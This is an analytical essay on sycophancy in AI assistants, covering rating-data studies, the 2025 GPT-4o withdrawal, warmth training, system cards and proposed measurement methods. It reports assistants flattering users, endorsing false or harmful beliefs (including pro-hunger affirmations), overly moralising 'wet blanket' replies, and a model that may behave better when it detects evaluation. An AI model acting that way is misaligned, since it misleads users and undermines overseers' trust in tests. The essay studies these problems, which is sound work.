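The best-known evidence that people favour answers that agree with them comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a data set that Anthropic had used to train assistants. In each pair, a person had chosen the answer they thought was better. The researchers had GPT-4 describe how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then worked out which features predicted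 the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

Training on these preferences had mixed effects. As Anthropic trained Claude 2, the model's feedback leaned further towards what users hoped to hear, and it repeated their mistakes more often. But some kinds of sycophancy decreased when the researchers generated many answers from another model and picked the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this training, so ratings can't have been the only cause.

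In another test, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers two replies to someone who believed a common misconception. One reply agreed persuasively and the other explained the mistake. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They didn't hold the belief themselves, so the agreeing reply didn't flatter them. When they chose it, it had probably convinced them. Some of the bias in rating data therefore comes from raters' ignorance rather than their vanity.

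In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta question how general the preference for agreement is. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so they had a language model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it, in three collections of human ratings. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one.

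| Collection | Who chose the answer | All claims | Wrong claims about moral or personal matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's data) | Crowdworkers told to choose as if they were the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak overall. Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and much of the preference came from cases where the user was right. But Chatbot Arena's raters are the most like ChatGPT's, since they are ordinary users choosing between answers to their own questions. They favoured agreement most strongly when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Cheng and colleagues found assistants siding with users in the same kind of case, where Reddit's readers had blamed the user.

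You would expect this pattern if people judge answers more kindly when they have a stake in the question. But it is far from proof, because the three collections also differ in the questions people asked and the instructions they got. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that someone voting for a favourite answer on a public site may judge differently from an annotator in a study about values.

Removing obviously flattering answers from the data may not solve the problem either. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers trained a model on pairs of answers written by two other models. The preferred answers agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.93% against 6.41%). A developer checking the pairs would have found almost no flattery to remove, but the trained model could still become more sycophantic,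 depending on which models had written them.

### Warmth without ratings

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may not have been the only cause, because the update was also meant to change the assistant's personality. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it wanted the default personality to feel "more intuitive and effective". A friendlier manner can make a model less accurate even when nobody rates its answers.

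Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and tested it on trivia, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Ibrahim also led the three-week trial.

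On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to nearly 12 when the user mentioned feeling sad. When three of the models were instead trained on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style, they were about as accurate as before or more accurate, so the training procedure itself didn't cause the extra errors.

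The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on one of them. A developer who ran only those tests would have seen nothing wrong, which may explain why OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good. But the experiment used simpler training than large companies use, and OpenAI hasn't said that it trained the April model to be warmer.

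Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI says memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee's team found that putting a matching profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### Raters, onlookers and testers

The users in the A/B test were the targets of the flattery. Each saw only their own conversations, and most had no reason to doubt praise for their work. If Vonk is right that people interpret flattery of themselves in a self-serving way, they are poor judges of it. The Times also reports that in March, before this update, people had written to OpenAI's leaders to say that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

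People who saw the screenshots online were observers, so they could compare the praise with the idea it was for, and they lost nothing by deciding that the praise was nonsense. Willison calls the behaviour a big story in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a blog post from the week of the withdrawal, and says that several journalists had already contacted him about it.

Unlike either group, OpenAI's expert testers had talked to many versions of the model about many things, so they could make the comparison Kelley described and see that the praise didn't depend on the work. An ordinary user could do this only by deliberately asking about something bad, and some did. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. That user was testing ChatGPT and had no wish to believe the reply.

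Some people, though, objected to flattery even when they were its target. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, describes ChatGPT giving users "absurd, unearned praise". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's most vocal users hated the update from the start. In Sun and Wang's experiment, praise combined with agreement made a chatbot seem less genuine, which may be one reason for these objections.

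Users in the A/B test may also have preferred the update for reasons other than flattery. It was supposed to bring newer information and better memory too, and when users preferred an answer, nobody could tell whether they liked one of those improvements or the compliment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". If it did make the model more intelligent, users may have put up with the new personality.

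### A bigger dose, a change of manner, or a few extreme examples

The outcry might have come in April because the flattery suddenly became much stronger, since Gordon found that obvious ingratiation works less well than the subtle kind. Altman said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. These included GG, the March version that OpenAI restored, which hadn't caused an outcry large enough for the company to withdraw it. But stronger flattery can't explain why opinions differed before and after the release, because users in the A/B test had the same version as everybody else and preferred it.

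Contrast with the previous version has the same weakness as an explanation, since users in the A/B test could also compare the new model with the one they were used to. It does help explain the reaction that August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. Because people complained both when ChatGPT became more flattering and when it became less so, some of the anger in each case may have been about the change itself, and would have faded if OpenAI had waited.

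The explanation that assumes the least about users' psychology is selection, since people posted the most absurd replies. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If only one in 10,000 received a reply absurd enough to post, there would be 50,000 screenshots. An A/B test with 100,000 users would include about ten such people, too few to change the average rating. Most users could have been content, or hardly noticed, while everyone on social media saw the worst replies. The A/B test would then have been accurate about typical conversations, and the outcry accurate about the most embarrassing ones.

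Selection probably explains much of the size of the outcry, but not the testers' reaction. They objected before anyone had posted a screenshot, and their job was to judge the model as a whole.

OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That may be good policy, but the episode is poor evidence that users tire of flattery. Complaints began almost immediately and OpenAI withdrew the model within days, so nobody learned whether the users who liked it would have tired of it after a month. OpenAI also hasn't published the ratings from that weekend, which would show whether ordinary users had turned against the model or only the vocal ones had.

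### What developers check before release

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over personality problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The Times notes that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that small fixes might help, but solving the problem would take larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

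Later models seem to flatter less. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit, found less sycophancy in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o when tested through the ordinary chat window, but the updated models still showed substantial levels of harmful behaviour.

Developers now report some of these checks in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Measuring both is sensible because a developer who tests only for flattery could pass by making the assistant too negative.

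Anthropic bases much of this on an automated behavioural audit, in which an AI system runs many simulated conversations with the new model and grades its behaviour. For another 2026 model, Anthropic also collected reports from people who had used it in a pilot, reviewed its training data and compared it with other companies' models. The pilot reports are the closest equivalent to the "vibe checks" that OpenAI overruled. In its July card, Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on the automated audit, but that assessment combines many behaviours, and a good overall score could hide a poor one for flattery.

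OpenAI describes a stricter process for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, in which the model had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it internally. OpenAI lists this evaluation among its protections against harmful cyber actions, and it would stop a flattering model only if it also measured flattery.

Automated audits avoid the main fault of the April tests, because the grader isn't the person receiving the compliment. But Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 can largely tell an evaluation from real use, so it might behave better when tested, although the company has seen only modest effects so far. Models also change after release. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested the same API endpoint (the connection through which other companies' software uses a model) two months apart and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

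## What does the psychology predict for short ratings and for longer-run judgments?

In April 2025, ChatGPT's users, OpenAI's expert testers and people who saw screenshots online judged the same model differently. Research on flattery gives reasons to expect such disagreements and suggests six predictions about who will rate a flattering assistant highly and for how long. Some predictions rest on several experiments with AI assistants and others mainly on research on students reading a shop leaflet, so they deserve different amounts of confidence.

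### Users will overrate flattery

Users will probably overrate flattering replies. Vonk found that people like a flatterer more when they are the ones being flattered than when they only watch. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the quality of flattering advice about 9% higher than that of critical advice.

Real ratings fit this too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the study of Claude conversations that The Decoder reported on, also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An automated classifier flagged interactions in which Claude might have distorted the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, for example by confirming a theory about what somebody else was thinking. Users gave the flagged interactions a thumbs-up more often than average, whatever the subject. However, nobody knows how the same users would have rated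 a franker reply.

To test the prediction directly, researchers could show users two replies with the same information, one of which adds praise that independent judges think undeserved. If users rated the two equally, the prediction would be wrong.

### Onlookers will rate the same conversation lower

A stranger who reads a flattering conversation should be less impressed than the user was, because the stranger can doubt the compliment without giving up praise for themselves. This prediction is based on Vonk's comparison of people who are flattered with people who observe it, and on Campbell and Kirmani's finding that onlookers have more attention to spare for the speaker's motives. It would be wrong if strangers preferred the flattering version of a conversation to a neutral one as strongly as users do. Du and colleagues note that an assistant normally flatters in private, so researchers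 have to recruit the onlookers. No published experiment seems to have had users and strangers rate the same AI transcripts.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which 877 people read conversations between someone else and a chatbot, then rated the chatbot. Their answers suggested three separate traits: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view without questioning it), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm for the conversation). The table shows how closely each trait correlated with readers' opinions of the chatbot in the second and third studies, where 0 means no correlation and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

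| Trait | Trust | Quality of information | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 | −0.18, −0.23 |
| Excitement | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.29, 0.32 |

Readers who found a chatbot obsequious trusted it less, but their trust was not related to uncritical agreement. These are correlations, and readers who already disliked a chatbot may have been quicker to call it obsequious. Still, they suggest that onlookers resist compliments better than they resist agreement.

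An onlooker's own opinions matter too. Rathje's participants thought a chatbot was unbiased when it agreed with them about gun control, and an onlooker who shared their politics would probably think so too. A fair test therefore needs onlookers who disagree with the user or have no opinion.

### Doubts will show up in ratings before they show up in behaviour

People who suspect an assistant of flattery will probably rate it lower when asked to think about it, but keep using it much as before. The main evidence is Chan and Sengupta's coupon experiment, in which more students chose the flattering store after three days than at first.

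An experiment with a chatbot found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 reasoning questions, mostly about physics and probability. (This is Cameron Jones, not the Edward Jones who wrote *Ingratiation*.) The students then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

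In one version, nobody told the students which answers were right. Students whose chatbot was always wrong suspected it made more mistakes, rating its errors at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the chatbot that was always right. But on the last question, 89% of them settled on the answer it argued for, compared with 90% in the other group.

Their doubts concerned accuracy rather than motive, so the parallel with flattery is loose. The researchers also found that flattering the student was the tactic most closely associated with a chatbot's success. But they did not assign some chatbots to flatter and others not to, so something else about those conversations could explain the success.

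The prediction would be wrong if users who said they doubted an assistant's praise cut their use of it to a similar degree. Some of the Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues moved to a competitor, but others kept ChatGPT for practical tasks. If the prediction is right, the number of people who return each day, which OpenAI looked at in its A/B tests, will be one of the last measures to reflect users' doubts.

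### People will go on liking an assistant that they no longer believe

Users should go on liking a flattering assistant after they stop finding it credible, because people can enjoy a compliment without believing it, as Swann found. In Lee's trivia study, players also liked a flattering computer more but followed its suggestions less.

This is the least secure of the six predictions. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, students learned the right answer after each conversation, and they rated the always-wrong chatbot as less likeable and less reliable. In Kirk's month-long trial, people enjoyed the friendly assistant less over time but found it just as helpful, which is the opposite of the predicted order.

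Neither result settles whether the prediction is right. The chatbot that gave wrong answers offered little else, so a student who stopped believing it had few other reasons to like it. Someone whom an assistant had consoled through a divorce might still like it after it gave them bad financial advice. Kirk's participants mostly had no way to learn whether the assistant was reliable, so they had little reason to believe it less. To test the prediction properly, researchers would need to ask about liking and credibility separately each week, and let some people find out that the advice was bad. The prediction would fail if both ratings fell together or if liking fell first.

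### Credibility will fall mainly where people find out

The psychology predicts that users will lose faith in a flattering assistant after they see a bad outcome or catch it in a contradiction, not simply because they receive more compliments. Similarly, Nadia learned more from two praised stories that turned out to be weak than from several compliments she couldn't check. Carro's participants, who could check factual answers, also relied less on a sycophantic assistant.

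The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Jones and colleagues randomly chose which students would learn the right answers. They ended with a question that the student had answered correctly and was very sure about, and the chatbot argued that the student was wrong.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Students who learned the right answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
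| Always right | 67% gave in | 38% gave in |
| Always wrong | 21% gave in | 48% gave in |

Students who learned the answers gave in much less often when the chatbot had a bad record. Among students who did not learn them, the record made no reliable difference, and the 10-point gap in favour of the chatbot with the bad record could easily be chance. Trust seemed to start high and fall when students saw mistakes, rather than grow as they saw correct answers.

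People sometimes trust a chatbot even after seeing clear evidence of its mistakes. When Jones and colleagues asked students about questions they were unsure of, 61% still sided with a chatbot that they had just seen get four answers wrong.

The thumbs ratings in *Who's in Charge?* show a similar split. Users who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them, often to a partner or relative, tended to regret it and gave fewer thumbs-up than average. Users who had come to believe something false gave more thumbs-up than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. The high ratings from misled users are more informative than the low ratings from users who sent messages, because the researchers identified many of the message cases by the regret that users expressed.

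People may notice a difference between chatbots without recognizing sycophancy as the cause. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, many of the novices who saw a difference between a sycophantic chatbot and a franker one attributed it to how they had worded their own questions.

It would count against this prediction if people who never learned how the advice turned out lost faith in a flattering assistant as fast as those who did. In the three-week trial of 2026, the flattering assistant kept its lead in helpfulness, the closest thing to a measure of credibility. That is what one would expect if few people learned how the advice turned out.

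### Obvious flattery will do worse than quiet agreement

An assistant that calls every question brilliant should get lower ratings than one that quietly takes the user's side. Gordon found that ingratiation between people worked less well when it was obvious, and Sun and Wang found that praise made an agreeing chatbot seem less genuine. Rehani's readers also marked down obsequiousness but not agreement. However, Naveed and Fain found no reliable difference between ratings of mildly and strongly flattering assistants.

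A better test would keep the information in each reply the same and add praise in small steps. If ratings kept rising or stayed flat even as the praise became extravagant, that would mean raters don't penalize obvious flattery.

If the prediction holds, training on short ratings could make an assistant seem less flattering without improving its advice. Users would mark down the crudest compliments and the developer would train them away, but the assistant would go on agreeing with people who are wrong.

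### How a one-week test can mislead

An example with invented numbers shows what these predictions could mean for a company's ratings. Suppose users rate two assistants every week on a seven-point scale, and flattery adds 0.5 points to every rating of one of them. Each week, 2% of its users who have not yet done so discover that it gave them bad advice. From then on they rate it 2 points lower. After n weeks, the flattering assistant's average advantage is:

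advantage = 0.5 − 2 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

The part in brackets is the share of users who have found out. After one week it is 2%, which lowers the average by 0.04 points, so a one-week test shows a gain of 0.46. The table also includes the case where only 0.5% of users find out each week.

| Week | Advantage if 2% find out each week | Advantage if 0.5% find out each week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.46 | +0.49 |
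| 4 | +0.34 | +0.46 |
| 8 | +0.20 | +0.42 |
| 15 | −0.02 | +0.36 |
| 26 | −0.32 | +0.26 |
| 52 | −0.80 | +0.04 |

At 2% a week, the advantage disappears in week 15. At 0.5%, it lasts until week 58. A company that averaged all the ratings since launch, rather than looking at the latest week, would notice even later. At 2% a week, its average would stay positive until week 29.

Flattery's 0.5-point advantage disappears once a quarter of users have found out, because a 2-point drop among a quarter of users lowers the average by 0.5. Faster discovery only makes this happen sooner. A one-week test measures the 0.5 points quite well but provides almost no information about how fast people find out or how much they mind. If nobody ever finds out, as may happen with advice about spirituality or an old quarrel, the flattering assistant keeps its advantage.

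Three weeks would also be too short to see the change. At 2% a week, the advantage would shrink from 0.46 to 0.38 between the first and third weeks, which could go undetected with a few hundred people in each group. The steady ratings in the three-week trial therefore don't rule out a later fall.

The example is simplified. Users may forgive a mistake, and the pleasure of flattery may fade. A user who discovers one bad answer may distrust the assistant only on that subject. Frank assistants also give bad advice, so the 2% is best read as the extra discoveries of bad answers that flattery causes.

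### When disillusioned users stop rating

The example also assumes that unhappy users keep giving ratings. If they all stopped, the only people still rating the assistant would be those who hadn't found out, so the average advantage would stay at 0.5 forever, even though about 65% of the original users would have found out by week 52. If only half of the unhappy users stopped rating, the advantage would last until week 26 instead of week 15.

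New users make this harder to spot, because they arrive without any bad experiences. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, showed mathematically how arrivals and departures can mislead a company that recommends things such as videos. In one simulation, a new algorithm made recommendations 75% better for one group of users and 6.25% worse for a larger group. The number of users rose for two periods, stayed above its old level until the seventh, and then settled below it. The benefit to the smaller group took effect quickly, while the small harm to the larger group took time to drive people away. An A/B test in the first period would have made the new algorithm look like a success.

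Ma's model is theoretical and isn't about flattery, but the same thing could happen with an assistant. New or occasional users might enjoy the compliments right away, while regular users gradually leave after seeing enough bad advice.

### Asking people other than the user

If users overrate flattery aimed at them, one remedy is to have someone else rate the conversation. In research by Rehani and colleagues, readers easily told a flattering chatbot from a challenging one. Three language models given the same questions also did so, across 838 conversations. The researchers didn't tell them that they were rating an AI.

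*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a language model to rate how flattering and how agreeable an assistant had been, and its ratings correlated highly with those of human research assistants. The study's main measure, however, was whether the assistant gave more reasons for what the user was already inclined to do than reasons against it. Counting reasons could catch an assistant that never compliments the user but leaves out inconvenient facts. Rathje's results suggest that leaving out such facts is the main way flattering chatbots change people's opinions.

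Rehani's tests were easy because one chatbot was told to flatter the user and the other to challenge them. The language models separated the two by more than four standard deviations, compared with about 2.3 for the human readers in the second study. The models may exaggerate obvious differences, and nobody knows how well they would judge two ordinary assistants that differ only slightly.

Onlookers also judge a quarrel from the same one-sided account that the assistant saw, and they can't tell whether a frightened user needed encouragement. Rehani's readers seemed untroubled by uncritical agreement, so a company that relied on their trust ratings could end up with an assistant that politely agrees with everyone.

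### Asking again after the advice has played out

A company can also ask users about advice weeks later, once they know what happened. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that people are better at judging an assistant when they learn the outcomes.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and Liu (2025) applied the idea to training. They argue that people who rate advice immediately have to guess how it will turn out, and that the assistant can influence the guess. A confident "you should definitely quit" makes quitting sound as if it will go well, so it gets a better rating. They instead showed raters a plausible computer-simulated outcome before asking for a rating. Models trained this way did better on several tests of truthfulness and reliability than models trained on immediate ratings.

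Simulated outcomes are only guesses, although Liang and colleagues argue mathematically that they help even when they come from the assistant's own model of the world. Real outcomes are slow to arrive and hard to interpret. Someone who quits a job on an assistant's advice may do well by luck, or badly because of a recession.

If people forget their doubts over time, as Chan and Sengupta's students may have done, asking them later how they feel about the assistant could produce a higher score than an immediate rating. Asking what happened after they took its advice might not.

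### Checking whether praise follows quality

Researchers can also leave out users' opinions and give an assistant work of known quality, to see whether it praises good work more than bad. Vennemeyer and colleagues used their measure of warranted praise to sort GPT-5.4's conversations into ten groups by how much praise the user had earned. Warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, but actual praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

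The wording of a user's message also affects how often a model praises excessively. When the researchers added "What do you think?" to a message, the share of GPT-5.4's replies with excessive praise rose from 7.1% to 15.2%. A developer who tests only one wording could badly misjudge how common such praise is.

The measure's main weakness is that somebody has to decide what praise the work deserves. Even the two teachers who checked it agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.581), and it matched their judgments less closely than its developers' judgments. People will probably disagree most about moral and personal questions, where assistants flatter most.

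Penalising praise can also go wrong. The score counts only excess praise, so an assistant that never praised anyone would get a perfect result. In the highest group, GPT-5.4 gave far less praise than users had earned according to the formula. That shortfall may be partly an artefact, because the researchers fitted the formula to judgments of whether praise was excessive and never asked whether there was too little. But if any of it is real, training the model simply to praise less would make it worse for people who had done something remarkable. Zhao and Epley found that sincere compliments have benefits. A fairer score would also count missing praise, much as Anthropic tracks "wet blanket" replies alongside sycophancy.

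### Keeping a comparison group for months

The most direct way to find out whether flattery loses its advantage is to keep a random group of users on a less flattering version for several months. *Early Detection of Long Term Evaluation Criteria in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019) describes a test of advertisements on a search page by the technology company Perion. The version with advertisements earned 2.2% more per user after two weeks, but the version without them was clearly ahead after three months, because users who saw the advertisements were less satisfied with the layout and more of them had left.

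Results can also change in the other direction over time. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper on experiments at Microsoft, distinguishes novelty effects, where interest in a new feature fades, from primacy effects, where interest grows as people get used to it. A frank assistant might benefit from a primacy effect if people find it cold at first and later value it.

A comparison group is necessary because people's opinions change with use, whatever the assistant does. Opinions changed in every group that Akbulut and colleagues studied, so without the other groups the researchers could have mistaken the effects of repeated use for effects of personalisation.

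Long comparisons are expensive, and companies now replace models so often that a six-month result may describe a model nobody uses any more. The company also has to withhold a new version's other improvements from the comparison group, or build a version that differs only in how much it flatters. Otherwise it will learn that people prefer one version but not why. Perion's test is also a single example, which the researchers chose because it illustrates the problem.

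### Counting people who leave

None of these comparisons works if the company hears only from people who stay. The simplest precaution is to compare the number of users in each group who still give ratings, as well as the average ratings. In the invented example, a quarter of the flattering assistant's users would have stopped giving ratings by week 15, while its average rating stayed the same.

Researchers can also keep people who give up chatbots in the analysis. The year-long survey *Living with AI Companions* did this by recording their use as zero. It also used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to reply and adjusts for differences between those who replied and those who didn't. Leaving out the people who had given up chatbots did not change the conclusions.

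Such a correction depends on assumptions about why people drop out. If the people angriest at their chatbot were also the least likely to answer, and nothing in their first questionnaire predicted this, the correction would not account for them.

In the three-week trial, the dropout rate for the flattering version did not differ significantly from the rates for the others. This is only mildly reassuring, since the participants were paid to finish.

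Departures are also hard to interpret. Some people leave because a rival is cheaper or a project has ended, and some who stay are unhappy. Nearly a quarter of the participants in Kirk's trial came to want the assistant more while enjoying it less. A company would need to ask a random sample of former users why they left, and probably pay them to answer, since they have little reason to help improve an assistant they have given up on.
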